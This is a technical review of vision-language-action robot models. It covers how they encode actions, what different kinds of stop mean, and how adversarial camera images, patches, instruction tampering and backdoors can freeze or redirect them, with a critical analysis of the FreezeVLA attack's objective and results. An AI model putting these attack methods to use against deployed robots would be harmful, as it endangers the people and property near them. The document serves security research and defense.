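# Attacks on the action outputs and stop conditions of vision-language-action robot models

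## How a vision-language-action model turns predictions into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. It is the robot's policy, the function that chooses the next action from sensor data. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to connect images with text, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) gave this class of models its name. It represented each robot movement as a short string of tokens, the symbols that a language model predicts, so that the network could learn movements the same way as sentences.

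Because images and words determine the robot's movement, anyone who controls part of an image or some of the words can influence how the robot moves. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that include printed patches in the camera's view, manipulated instructions, and freezing attacks, which use inputs designed to keep a policy outputting inaction. What an attack can achieve depends heavily on the form of the model's output. Some VLAs emit no symbols, and in those that do, one wrong symbol may shift an arm by less than a millimeter or by as much as a single step allows.

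### One control step

Suppose a robot arm with a gripper stands at a table and is instructed to put a cup on a plate. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of the same name with 7 billion parameters. Its input is the instruction and one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. Some other VLAs also take in the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. In OpenVLA, two vision encoders turn small patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a small network called the projector converts those lists into the format in which a language model receives words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the image and instruction together and predicts seven tokens.

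Each token stands for one degree of freedom, or independently commanded dimension of motion: movement along x, y and z, rotation in roll, pitch and yaw, and the gripper. The first six are changes from the hand's current pose. RT-2 adds an eighth number, a command that ends the episode. Software converts the tokens back into physical quantities, a controller moves the arm, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. OpenVLA runs about six cycles per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, runs one to three.

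Most VLAs learn by imitation. For a demonstration with observations $o$, actions $a$ and instruction $\ell$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell),$$

which falls as the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives more probability to the action the demonstrator took. Collisions and contact forces do not appear in this formula. Whatever a VLA has absorbed about them comes indirectly, from demonstrations in which people mostly avoided accidents, and an adversarial image may resemble none of those demonstrations.

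### Uniform bins, with one action worked through

The action tokenizer converts continuous motions into tokens and back. RT-2 and OpenVLA both use the simplest scheme, which divides the range of each dimension into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token. Llama's tokenizer had too few spare entries for this, so OpenVLA's developers overwrote its 256 least used tokens.

RT-2's bins cover the full range of values in the training data, while OpenVLA's cover only the 1st to the 99th percentile, so that a few outliers do not widen every bin. OpenVLA's narrower range also limits attacks, because no token can command a step outside it.

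For a worked example, take an arm described by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec2*. It moves at up to 1.2 meters per second and receives 15 commands per second, so it can cover at most 80 mm along one axis per step. Let the range for x run from −80 to 80 mm, and let the right action be 21 mm. Normalizing to the interval from −1 to 1 gives

$$\tilde a = \frac{21}{80} = 0.2625.$$

The bin index is $256(\tilde a + 1)/2 = 161.6$ rounded down, which is 161. To decode, the software takes the midpoint of that bin, $-1 + (2 \cdot 161 + 1)/256 = 0.2617$, and multiplies by 80 to get 20.9 mm. Encoding and decoding changed the value by less than a tenth of a millimeter. The table shows the effect other tokens would have had in the same position.

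| Token for x | Normalized value | Commanded movement |
|---|---|---|
| Bin 161 (correct) | 0.262 | 20.9 mm |
| Bin 162 | 0.270 | 21.6 mm |
| Bin 128 | 0.004 | 0.3 mm |
| Bin 255 | 0.996 | 79.7 mm |
| Bin 0 | −0.996 | −79.7 mm |

A one-bin error moves the hand 0.6 mm off course, and the policy can correct it using the next camera image. Bin 255 commands nearly the largest possible step. Bin 0 commands the same step backwards, which leaves the hand about 10 cm from where it should be after a fifteenth of a second. Each of these errors changes only one of the seven tokens, so the number of tokens an attack changes is a poor guide to its physical effect. The training loss does not distinguish between these errors either, because it treats the bins as unrelated categories and depends only on the probability of the correct one.

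Qu, Song and colleagues (2025) replace the equal bins with adaptive grids in *SpatialVLA*. They fit a bell curve to the training data for each variable and place the boundaries so that every bin is equally probable. Bins are narrow where movements are common and wide where they are rare. With 16 bins and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the normalized scale, for instance, a bin next to the center would be about 0.05 wide, while the last would stretch from 0.46 to 1. An error of one bin therefore changes the action much more near the ends of the range than in the middle.

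SpatialVLA also describes translation by direction and distance. It encodes the whole translation in one token, the whole rotation in another and the gripper in a third. Predicting three tokens per step is faster than predicting seven, but a single wrong token can change all three coordinates of a movement.

### Action chunks and compressed tokens

If a VLA predicts one action at a time, the robot can act only as often as the network makes a prediction. Many VLAs instead predict an action chunk, which is several consecutive actions from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of them before the next prediction. This makes the motion smoother and requires less computation per step.

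While the robot executes a batch of predicted actions, it does not take new images into account. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) predicts 50 actions at a time. The paper's 20 Hz arms execute 16 of these before the next prediction, which takes 0.8 seconds, and its 50 Hz robots execute 25, which takes half a second. One manipulated image can therefore control the 20 Hz arms for 0.8 seconds, long enough to travel almost a meter at the worked example's speed of 1.2 meters per second, if nothing further down the control chain intervenes.

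When the chunk consists of tokens, the model produces them one after another. This is autoregressive decoding, and it gives a sequence $q_1, \dots, q_L$ the probability

$$p(q_{1:L} \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c),$$

where $c$ stands for the images and the instruction. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so an early error feeds into everything after it. With plain binning, $L$ equals the number of steps times the number of dimensions. One second of motion for a two-armed robot with 14 dimensions at 50 Hz takes 700 tokens.

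In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that binning also impairs learning at high sampling rates. They trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points, and sampled the curve at 25 to 800 steps. The curve was equally complex each time, but the error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the network just repeated its first value. Neighboring actions in a fast sequence are almost identical, so each new token carries almost no information, and the network can reach a low loss by copying the previous one.

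Their remedy, FAST, borrows from image compression. It normalizes the chunk by the same percentiles as OpenVLA and then applies a discrete cosine transform to each dimension, which rewrites the $H$ values over time as a sum of slow and fast waves. In the form that Chan and Kao (2026) give in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, the coefficient for frequency $k$ in dimension $d$ is

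$$\hat A_{k,d} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A_{t,d} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\left(t + \tfrac12\right)k\right).$$

FAST then scales and rounds these coefficients, which turns most of them into zeros, and orders them from lowest to highest frequency. Byte-pair encoding, a method from text processing, merges frequent combinations into single tokens. This shortens the two-armed example from 700 tokens to 53 on average, and one second of motion for a seven-dimensional arm at 15 Hz from 105 tokens to 29. The number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk, and some sequences the model might produce do not decode into a valid motion.

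A FAST token does not correspond to a single timestep. For $k=0$ the cosine equals 1 throughout, so that coefficient is the sum of the actions in the chunk, and an error in it shifts every action by the same amount. Chan and Kao tested how much the early tokens matter, in order to let users guide a robot. They used π0-FAST, the version of π0 that predicts FAST tokens, on a Franka arm whose chunks took 8 to 36 tokens. Replacing the first token with one that encoded a chosen direction sent the arm to the intended block in 38% of trials, and replacing the first two did so in every trial. When they replaced two later tokens instead, the arm still picked up a block but followed the chosen direction less often. An attacker who controls only the camera image cannot write tokens directly into the output as Chan and Kao did, but their result suggests that such an attacker needs to corrupt only the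 first few predictions to redirect a whole chunk.

Another family of tokenizers learns its encoding from data. An encoder network compresses each action chunk into a fixed number of tokens, and a decoder network turns them back into actions. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 32 actions in 8 tokens. The decoder accepts any combination of tokens, so every sequence of the right length yields some motion, though not necessarily a sensible one. Liu and colleagues train their own tokenizer so that the first tokens set the coarse shape of the movement and later ones refine it, which lets decoding stop early and still give a usable chunk.

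Compression leaves small errors that can add up. Dong and colleagues measured the effect on LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm carries out instructed tabletop tasks. The tasks are divided into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and 10. Researchers usually report the share of tasks completed, averaged over the suites, and much of the work on attacking VLAs uses the same measure.

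Dong and colleagues encoded recorded demonstrations, decoded them and replayed the result without camera feedback. The FAST tokenizer reproduced individual actions to within 1 mm, yet the arm drifted by about 40 mm over an episode and only 90% of the replays succeeded. Their own tokenizer, which corrects each step for the error left by the previous ones, kept the drift below 5 mm, and 97% of its replays succeeded. A policy with a working camera would correct such drift. An attacker who controls the image can interfere with that correction, so a small bias that always points the same way may do more damage than expected for its size.

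### Flow matching

π0 avoids tokens for its actions altogether. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, turns random noise into a chunk of continuous values. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out the method, flow matching, in compact form. Take a demonstrated chunk $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix them in proportion $t$:

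$$a_t = t\,\epsilon + (1-t)\,a.$$

The mixture is pure noise at $t=1$ and the clean chunk at $t=0$. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - a$, the direction from data to noise. At run time there is no demonstration, so the software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity. Black and colleagues take 10 such steps, which *MambaAct* (2026) describes as a common choice.

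π0 takes 73 milliseconds to make the whole prediction on a consumer graphics card. Pertsch and colleagues report that the token-based π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds per chunk on the same type of card, mainly because it runs the full language model once for every token.

A model of this type has no bins for its actions and no end-of-sequence token, the symbol with which a language model closes its output. (Black and colleagues use "action tokens" to mean slots that hold continuous values.) Attacks that work by eliciting a particular symbol therefore don't apply, and the attacker has to change the continuous values through the image and text features that steer the action expert. But the attacker is also no longer limited by the built-in ceiling of bin 255. The last layer of π0's action expert is a plain linear map, which does not confine its outputs to the range of the training data,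 so any firm limit on step size has to come from elsewhere.

### What current models use

The field has moved toward continuous output. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (November 2026) describes early VLAs as predicting tokens and more recent ones as using diffusion or flow generators. Diffusion, which is closely related to flow matching, refines noise step by step. Tokens are still used because they help in training. According to *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026), fine-tuning on discrete tokens preserves more of what the vision-language model already knew than fine-tuning through a continuous head.

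Several current models therefore combine discrete tokens with flow matching. According to *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026), π0.5, the successor to π0, is trained first on discrete tokens and then with flow matching. In *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) join a vision-language model that uses FAST-style tokens to a flow-matching action expert. Purely token-based policies remain competitive. One that used the tokenizer of Dong and colleagues completed 98.2% of LIBERO tasks. So an attack on action tokens applies directly to RT-2, OpenVLA, π0-FAST and newer token-based models, but its effect on flow-matching or hybrid models needs to be tested separately.

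### Between the policy and the motors

None of these outputs drives a motor directly. In the scheme that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *SoK*, a review of robot security, the policy hands its action to a kinematics controller, which works out feasible motion commands from the robot's current state, and the hardware executes those. If the policy asks for a hand velocity $v$, the controller needs joint velocities $\dot q$. Chan and Kao compute them for their users' steering commands as

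$$\dot q = J(q)^{\dagger} v,$$

where the matrix $J(q)$ describes how the hand moves when each joint turns, and $\dagger$ denotes a form of inverse that also works for arms with more joints than strictly necessary. The conversion depends on the arm's posture. Near some postures, such as a fully stretched arm, a modest hand velocity calls for very fast joint motion, so a limit on the hand's step does not by itself limit the joints. Below this, fast feedback loops compare the measured motion with the commanded motion and adjust the motors.

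Lower layers may therefore clip, reshape or refuse a bad output from the policy. How much they can correct depends on how directly the policy controls the motors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that planning and constrained control can check a high-level proposal, but that little can be corrected downstream if the policy outputs motor torques directly. The models above usually output a small displacement of the hand, which falls between these cases. A controller can check this displacement against speed and workspace limits, but the output's seven numbers are not enough to determine whether the movement serves the instruction.

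### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The most common object of attack is the camera image. In a digital attack the adversary changes pixels after the camera has recorded them, within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. With 256 brightness levels per color, a budget of 4/255 permits a shift of four levels up or down, which people rarely notice. If $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the change and $y^\ast$ the output the attacker wants, a typical objective reads

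$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta, \ell),\, y^\ast\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the model's output and $y^\ast$. For a token-based VLA the target can be a particular action token, and the ordinary training loss will serve as $\mathcal{L}$.

This threat model assumes an attacker who can rewrite every camera frame. Such an attacker already has access to the robot's software or network, and might be able to alter the motor commands just as easily. An adversarial patch is an optimized image region, often a printed sticker, that can be conspicuous but covers only part of the view. Placing one requires access to the room but not to the computer. However, the patch has to keep working as the lighting and camera angle change, and testing it only in simulation does not show that it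 will.

An attacker can also act through the instruction, either by typing it or by tampering with text that the robot receives from elsewhere. If the robot takes spoken commands, the attacker can use sound. Gong and colleagues cite work in which voice interaction led robots controlled by language models to unsafe actions. Li and colleagues also list the robot's joint readings as an input that can be attacked, for models that use them. An attacker who reaches the training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior later.

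An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as access to its input. A white-box attacker can read the parameters and compute which pixel changes move the output as desired. This access is plausible for systems built on OpenVLA because anyone can download its weights, although a privately fine-tuned copy will differ from the public one. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build the attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers.

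Attack goals vary too. An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails at its task in any way, while a targeted one must produce a specific result, such as no movement, an open gripper or a step in a chosen direction. The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a paper's criterion, and each paper sets that criterion to match its own goal, so equal rates may describe different outcomes. LIBERO's task score also hides differences in outcome, because it counts an arm that freezes above the table and an arm that slams into it as the same failure. A drop in the score is still easy to attribute to the attack, since unattacked policies now finish nearly every LIBERO task.

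## What it means for a robot policy to stop

Papers on attacking VLAs use "stop" and "freeze" for events in different parts of a robot, such as a neural network outputting a token or a switch cutting power to the motors. Both may look like a motionless arm to an onlooker, but they differ in what the motors do, whether the arm can start again by itself and who has to intervene. The table separates six kinds of stop. Its first five rows assume an arm whose position controller holds the last target when no new command arrives.

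| Stop | Who or what decides | What the motors do next | Motor power | What restarts the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token | Policy | Finish the actions already decoded, then hold position | On | The next prediction |
| "Terminate" action | Policy | Hold position, since no more commands come | On | A person or program that starts a new episode |
| No-op | Policy | Hold position | On | The next prediction |
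| Fallback after failed decoding | A rule the programmer wrote in advance | Follow the rule, for example hold or repeat the last action | Usually on | The next valid output, or a person if the program has crashed |
| "Stop" function | Language-model planner | Whatever the function triggers, usually a controlled halt | Usually on | The planner's next call, or a user |
| Protective or emergency stop | Safety system, after a signal from a sensor or a person | Brake | On or off, depending on the stop category | An automatic restart or a manual reset |

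### Stops in the policy's output

In a VLA whose action chunks vary in token length, every chunk ends with an end-of-sequence token, and the robot keeps moving because the model then predicts the next chunk. The robot comes to a standstill only if the token appears so early that the chunk contains no usable motion and if this repeats in the following cycles.

A "terminate" action ends the episode. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of RT-2, gave its mobile robot seven outputs for the arm, three for the base and one that selects a mode: move the arm, move the base or terminate. The robot receives commands three times per second until the policy selects "terminate" or the episode reaches a preset number of steps. Brohan and colleagues intended the command in RT-2 to signal that the robot had completed the task. An attacker who triggers it could therefore make an unfinished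 task look finished to any software that relies on the signal. RT-2 can output only valid action tokens during robot tasks, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because termination is a valid action. The terminate command also comes first in RT-2's action string, so the model predicts it before any movement.

No-ops can freeze a robot even without an attacker. In *BridgeData V2*, one of OpenVLA's training datasets, every demonstration began with an all-zero action. *OpenVLA* reports that a policy trained on the unmodified data often predicted all-zero actions and froze. A motionless arm leaves the camera image almost unchanged, so the policy probably tends to repeat its previous action. Deleting the first step of each demonstration solved the problem in most cases.

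The same developers could not retrain RT-2-X, a closed version of RT-2 trained on data from many robots, so they always executed its second most likely action. They also tried using the second choice only when the first was a no-op (all zeros), but this worked less well, which they attribute to short pauses from the extra queries. Developers can therefore override no-ops, but doing so can make the motion worse, and sometimes the robot should wait.

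### The "do nothing" token in OpenVLA

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a freezing attack and uses "freeze" for whichever token makes a model inactive. For SpatialVLA and π0, it names the end-of-sequence token, although π0's flow-matching head produces actions without one. For OpenVLA, it names a special "do nothing" token, but each of OpenVLA's seven tokens controls only one dimension, so a single token can prevent movement in at most one dimension.

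The obvious candidate is the token for the middle bin, repeated in every position. With 256 equal bins, the middle of the range lies on the border between bins 127 and 128, whose midpoints are −1/256 and 1/256 on the normalized scale. (If the software uses 256 bin edges instead, it has 255 bins, and the midpoint of the middle one is exactly zero.) However, a normalized zero does not generally mean zero motion. OpenVLA's scale runs from the 1st percentile of the training data, $q_{1}$, to the 99th, $q_{99}$, so a normalized value $\tilde a$ becomes

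$$a = q_{1} + \frac{\tilde a + 1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{1}).$$

For $\tilde a = 0$ this gives $(q_1 + q_{99})/2$, the midpoint between the two percentiles, which is zero only if $q_1 = -q_{99}$.

Suppose an arm in the training data mostly reached forward, with percentiles of −20 and 40 mm for x. The middle of the range then commands 10 mm of forward motion at every step. At OpenVLA's rate of about six steps per second, an arm meant to be frozen would advance 6 cm per second. The bin closest to zero motion is number 85, which decodes to 0.04 mm. The other dimensions have their own percentiles, so the token closest to zero motion may be different for each.

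The gripper has no neutral token. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026), which fine-tunes OpenVLA, describes the first six action dimensions as changes and the seventh as the gripper's state. To keep the gripper as it is, the model must output "closed" when the gripper holds a cup and "open" when it is empty and approaching one, so no fixed string of seven tokens leaves the robot unchanged in both situations. An attack that makes OpenVLA output a chosen token has therefore not necessarily stopped the arm, and only measuring the arm's movement can show whether it did.

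π0-FAST can produce an output that the software cannot decode. The programmer chooses how the software handles that case. It might repeat the previous action, end the program, or substitute a row of zeros. If it inserts the zeros before converting normalized values to physical ones, the arm again moves by the midpoint of each range.

### Stops ordered by a planner

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which chooses among ready-made functions and leaves the details of movement to other software. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a household robot of this kind and disrupted it with false spoken warnings. Its planner chooses from 25 functions, including ones for navigating, picking up an object and alerting a person, and one called "stop".

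Steinberg and Gal limit their claims to the planner's decisions. The function's name does not determine how fast the robot brakes, whether the motors stay on or what happens to an object in its hand. A developer could implement the function as a pause between tasks or connect it to a protective stop, and the same attack would have different physical results in each case.

### Stops ordered by the safety system

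Industrial robots have a safety system that can stop the machine regardless of what the policy predicts. The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. The robot manufacturer Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines them as follows:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path.
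- **Category 1** keeps power on while the robot brakes along its path and removes it once the robot stands still.
- **Category 2** is a controlled stop that leaves the power on.

Cutting the power does not stop an arm instantly. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that inertia would keep its arms' joints turning, so the brakes have to engage at the moment the power is cut. Someone must then release the stop and switch the drives back on before the robot can move again.

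The red emergency button on a Universal Robots robot triggers a category 1 stop. A light curtain or a safety scanner triggers a category 2 stop, which the company calls a safeguard stop. The system then checks that the robot stays still, and motion can resume automatically or after a manual reset, depending on the configuration.

The two parts of ISO 10218:2025 set the current rules for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, summarizes the changes. Robots must have a protective stop that ends all hazardous machine functions the protective devices are meant to control. By default, this stop must reach performance level d, the second highest of five reliability levels, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The default for an emergency stop is one level lower. Designers may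 depart from these defaults after a more extensive risk assessment. A stop that depends on a VLA's next token has no performance level rating.

A protective stop can leave the power on. *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 1, links it to the "operational stop" in the European Union's Machinery Directive. During such a stop, the actuators stay powered, and the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. Since September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the directive's corresponding requirements. However, ISO (2025) limits the series in Part 1 to workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults, so a household robot may have no such safety system.

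### When standing still is dangerous

Whether stopping is safe depends on the robot and what it is doing at the time. A robot arm bolted to a table usually becomes less dangerous when it stops. But a robot that stalls or acts late can also collide with something or drop its load, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on the availability of AI systems.

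An arm that holds a load needs a working gripper as well as working brakes. If the gripper uses suction and a power cut also switches off its pump, the arm may stay in place while the load falls. ISO 10218:2025 now requires a separate "normal stop", for example for the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, this stop should avoid releasing the load unintentionally. A no-op from the policy normally keeps the power on, so the grip holds as long as the gripper command remains "closed". Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) also has a clause on stopping associated equipment, such as a conveyor that feeds the robot, but a policy that only outputs no-ops may give the conveyor no signal to stop.

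Stopping can prolong an injury if a gripper is pressing on a person. The standard distinguishes a passing contact, in which the body part can move away, from a quasi-static one, in which it is clamped. In the second case brakes can hold the person in place, and so can motors that hold their position. Suppose the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per meter and its target lies 3 cm beyond the point of contact. It then pushes with

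$$F = 2000 \times 0.03 = 60 \text{ newtons},$$

about the weight of 6 kg. A no-op that repeats the old target maintains this force. If the controller instead measures each displacement from the hand's actual position, a zero displacement moves the target back to the hand and the force fades. Freeing the person may still require the gripper to open or the arm to back away, which a frozen policy will not command.

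A two-legged humanoid stays upright by constantly correcting its balance. Stop categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off, so an unsupported humanoid would collapse. Category 2 leaves the power on, but holding every joint at a fixed angle in the middle of a step can also tip the robot over. A freezing attack on the VLA may do less harm if the VLA only moves the arms and a separate controller, which can keep running when the VLA stops, handles balance.

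A no-op may not stop a vehicle. If the policy outputs acceleration, zero means that the car keeps its speed, and at 50 km/h it travels about 14 meters every second. Full braking is risky when other cars follow closely, and a car stopped in a traffic lane is an obstacle. Wang and colleagues list collisions after sudden stops as a possible consequence of freezing, though they did not test this. The safest response is often to pull over, which requires the vehicle to steer and brake for several more seconds.

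A stop is safe only if it leaves the machine in a safe state. A humanoid or a car needs further controlled motion to reach such a state, so a controller that the attack has not disabled must be able to produce that motion.

### Defining denial of service for robots

In computer security, an attack on integrity makes a system produce wrong results, while an attack on availability, usually called denial of service, keeps it from providing its service. Gu and colleagues reserve "latency attack" for attacks that increase computing work or delay. They treat freezing as a related but separate problem, because a policy can output only no-ops at its normal speed. They classify attacks that cause repeated wrong movements mainly as integrity attacks.

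For the owner of a robot, however, an arm that circles aimlessly above the table is as unavailable as a frozen one. Steinberg and Gal take this into account for planners. Besides hard stops, they count every disruptive action that does not advance the task, such as a false alert or an endless series of acknowledgments. Extended from planners to motion, their approach leads to the following definition:

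An attack denies service if it makes a robot stop, stall or move without making progress, and this prevents the robot from completing a task it would otherwise have completed in the available time.

The definition includes a false protective stop, a policy whose commands arrive too late, and an arm that keeps missing the cup. It excludes a justified stop in front of a real hazard, because no attacker caused it. An attack that makes the robot put the cup in the trash instead of on the plate violates integrity, since the robot completes a task the attacker chose. The categories can overlap. For example, an arm that strikes a person and then shuts down causes both an injury and a loss of service.

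Measuring denial of service requires a comparison with undisturbed operation, because robots also waste time on their own. In Steinberg and Gal's control trials, without any injected warning, the planner based on the model Qwen3-VL chose disruptive actions in 9.8% to 59.8% of cases, depending on the defensive instructions in its prompt. For systems with deadlines, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the difference

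$$p_{\text{attack}} - p_{\text{clean}},$$

where $p$ is the share of deadlines missed. A ratio would be undefined for a system that never misses one in normal operation. Applied to a robot, $p$ can be the share of tasks not finished in time.

Gu and colleagues also recommend measuring how long a system takes to recover once the attack ends. Two attacks that cause the same number of task failures can have very different recovery times. A policy that outputs no-ops because of a manipulated image may resume as soon as the next clean image arrives, whereas a robot that has cut its own motor power may stand idle until someone restarts it.

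## Images that make a policy stop acting

An attacker can also stop a robot by altering what its camera records. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues presented FreezeVLA, a method for computing images that make a VLA do nothing, whatever the user asks for. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) counts FreezeVLA among relatively few attacks that aim directly at a robot's execution or availability. FreezeVLA's success rates are high, but they were measured on individual images rather than working robots.

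### One image against many instructions

The FreezeVLA attacker has white-box access to the model and can change every pixel of a camera image, but cannot read or alter the user's instruction. Not knowing the instruction makes the attack harder, because pixel changes that freeze the model when the user asks it to put a bowl on a plate may not work when the user asks it to open a drawer.

Wang and colleagues therefore optimize each image against 20 guessed instructions at once, which they call reference prompts. They also make these guesses harder to defeat. An inner search finds the word in each prompt with the most influence on the outcome, replaces it with a synonym and keeps the replacement if the model becomes less likely to freeze. An outer search then adjusts the image so that the model freezes despite the resistant wordings, and the two searches alternate. With $x$ as the original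 image, $x'$ as the manipulated one, $\epsilon$ as the perturbation budget and $\mathrm{Syn}(p_i)$ as the rewordings of prompt $p_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{20}\; \max_{p_i^\star \in \mathrm{Syn}(p_i)} \big[-\log \pi_\theta(\text{freeze} \mid x', p_i^\star)\big].$$

The term in brackets is large when the model is unlikely to output the freeze token. The choice of words increases it, and the choice of image decreases it.

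The paper's min-max formula minimizes a loss over images, but its update rule adds the gradient of that loss to the image, which would increase the loss. This is probably a notation error, since moving the image in the wrong direction would make freezing less likely, and the measured freezing rates went up.

The inner search soon produces phrases that no user would say. In one published example, the instruction is to put a bowl on "the scale", which becomes "the weighing machine" and, one round later, "the see cable car". The rewordings are therefore poor predictions of how people rephrase a request, and they probably help by spreading the prompts over a wider range of the model's possible inputs.

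### How much the min-max step adds

Wang and colleagues tested SpatialVLA, OpenVLA and a model they call π0 on images from the four LIBERO suites, with a budget of 4/255. They either drew the reference prompts at random from other datasets or had OpenAI's language model o3 list tasks a robot might perform in each image. They then tested each finished image with the real LIBERO instruction. The table gives the percentage of images that froze each model, averaged over the suites.

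| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | "π0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| One prompt | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 random prompts | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 random prompts and synonym search | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
| 20 prompts from o3 | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| 20 prompts from o3 and synonym search | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

Most of the gain comes from using many prompts. On OpenVLA, the full attack beats the single-prompt attack by 78.4 percentage points, and using 20 random prompts without synonym search provides 75 of those points. When the prompts come from o3, the min-max step adds 2.0 points on OpenVLA, 3.2 on SpatialVLA and 10.7 on π0.

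The two smaller gains could be chance. Nearly all of the paper's percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 images per suite and 1,024 per model. If so, the gain on OpenVLA is about 20 images and the gain on SpatialVLA about 33. Each is about two standard errors or less if treated as a difference between two independent samples. The gain on π0, about 110 images, is too large to be chance, but more than half of it comes from LIBERO-Spatial, where the rate rose from 18.4% to 41.1%. Every instruction in that suite is to put the same black bowl on the same plate, and only the bowl's starting position differs. On that suite, o3's more varied guesses did no better than random ones.

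On two of the three models, combining o3's prompts with the synonym search yields a smaller average gain than the sum of their separate gains, although Wang and colleagues describe the combination as a synergy that exceeds the sum of its parts. Compared with 20 random prompts, o3's prompts alone add 21.1 points on SpatialVLA and the synonym search alone adds 16.1, but both together add only 24.3. On π0 the corresponding gains are 23.7, 28.8 and 34.4 points. The two techniques seem to help in largely the same way, by exposing the image to more varied language during optimization. An attacker with a good source of varied prompts could skip the synonym search and lose little, at least against OpenVLA and SpatialVLA.

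Experiments on SpatialVLA with different numbers of prompts support this reading. With a single random prompt, the full min-max attack froze the model on 20.0% of images, no more than the plain single-prompt attack. The rate rose steeply up to about ten prompts and more slowly after that.

The perturbation budget mattered at least as much. At 1/255 almost no image froze SpatialVLA, while at 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range) and 16/255 more than 95% did on average. Few people watch the frames that a robot's policy receives, so an attacker inside the video feed has little reason to stop at 4/255. Longer optimization also helped the attack. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for their main results partly to save computing time, so the rates in the table are not upper limits.

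### What counted as frozen

Wang and colleagues measure success as the percentage of adversarial images that put the model into a "consistent paralysis state". Each trial uses one image and one instruction, and the model's output never moves an arm, even a simulated one, to produce the next image. They list the lack of tests on a physical robot as a limitation. These trials can't show that a robot stays paralyzed, although the paper's title and abstract suggest that it does. They also can't support the statement in Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety that the attack results in "total operational paralysis".

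A rate measured on single images allows very different outcomes on a working robot. OpenVLA makes about six predictions per second, so staying frozen for ten seconds takes 60 inactive predictions in a row. If every frame after the first is effectively the same, the model's response never changes and 95.4% of robots stay frozen. If each new frame is instead an independent draw with the same success rate, the probability falls to

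$$0.954^{60} \approx 0.06.$$

Real frames lie somewhere in between. A single missed prediction may also barely help the user, since the arm might move a few centimeters and freeze again.

Random noise within the same budget froze OpenVLA on 8.3% of images, and on 16.2% of those in LIBERO-Spatial, but never froze the other two models. This noise was not designed to freeze the model, so OpenVLA probably outputs its "do nothing" token for some of these scenes anyway. The paper does not give the rate for unmodified images, which is needed to separate the freezes that would happen anyway from those caused by changing the image.

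Later papers have reprinted FreezeVLA's numbers under different definitions of success. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on three VLAs, defines success for freezing attacks as the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout execution. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists FreezeVLA's four OpenVLA results in a table where the success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot fails its task. The figures are the same in all three papers, but a freeze on one image, an arm that never moves and a failed task are different events, and their rates would be very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point in every suite.

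### Which π0 did they test?

Wang and colleagues use the end-of-sequence token as π0's freeze token, but their appendix describes the model as having "continuous diffusion policy heads". This description matches the original π0, which has no end-of-sequence token to attack. At least one of the two descriptions must be wrong, and Wang and colleagues have posted only one version of the paper, so no revision clarifies which.

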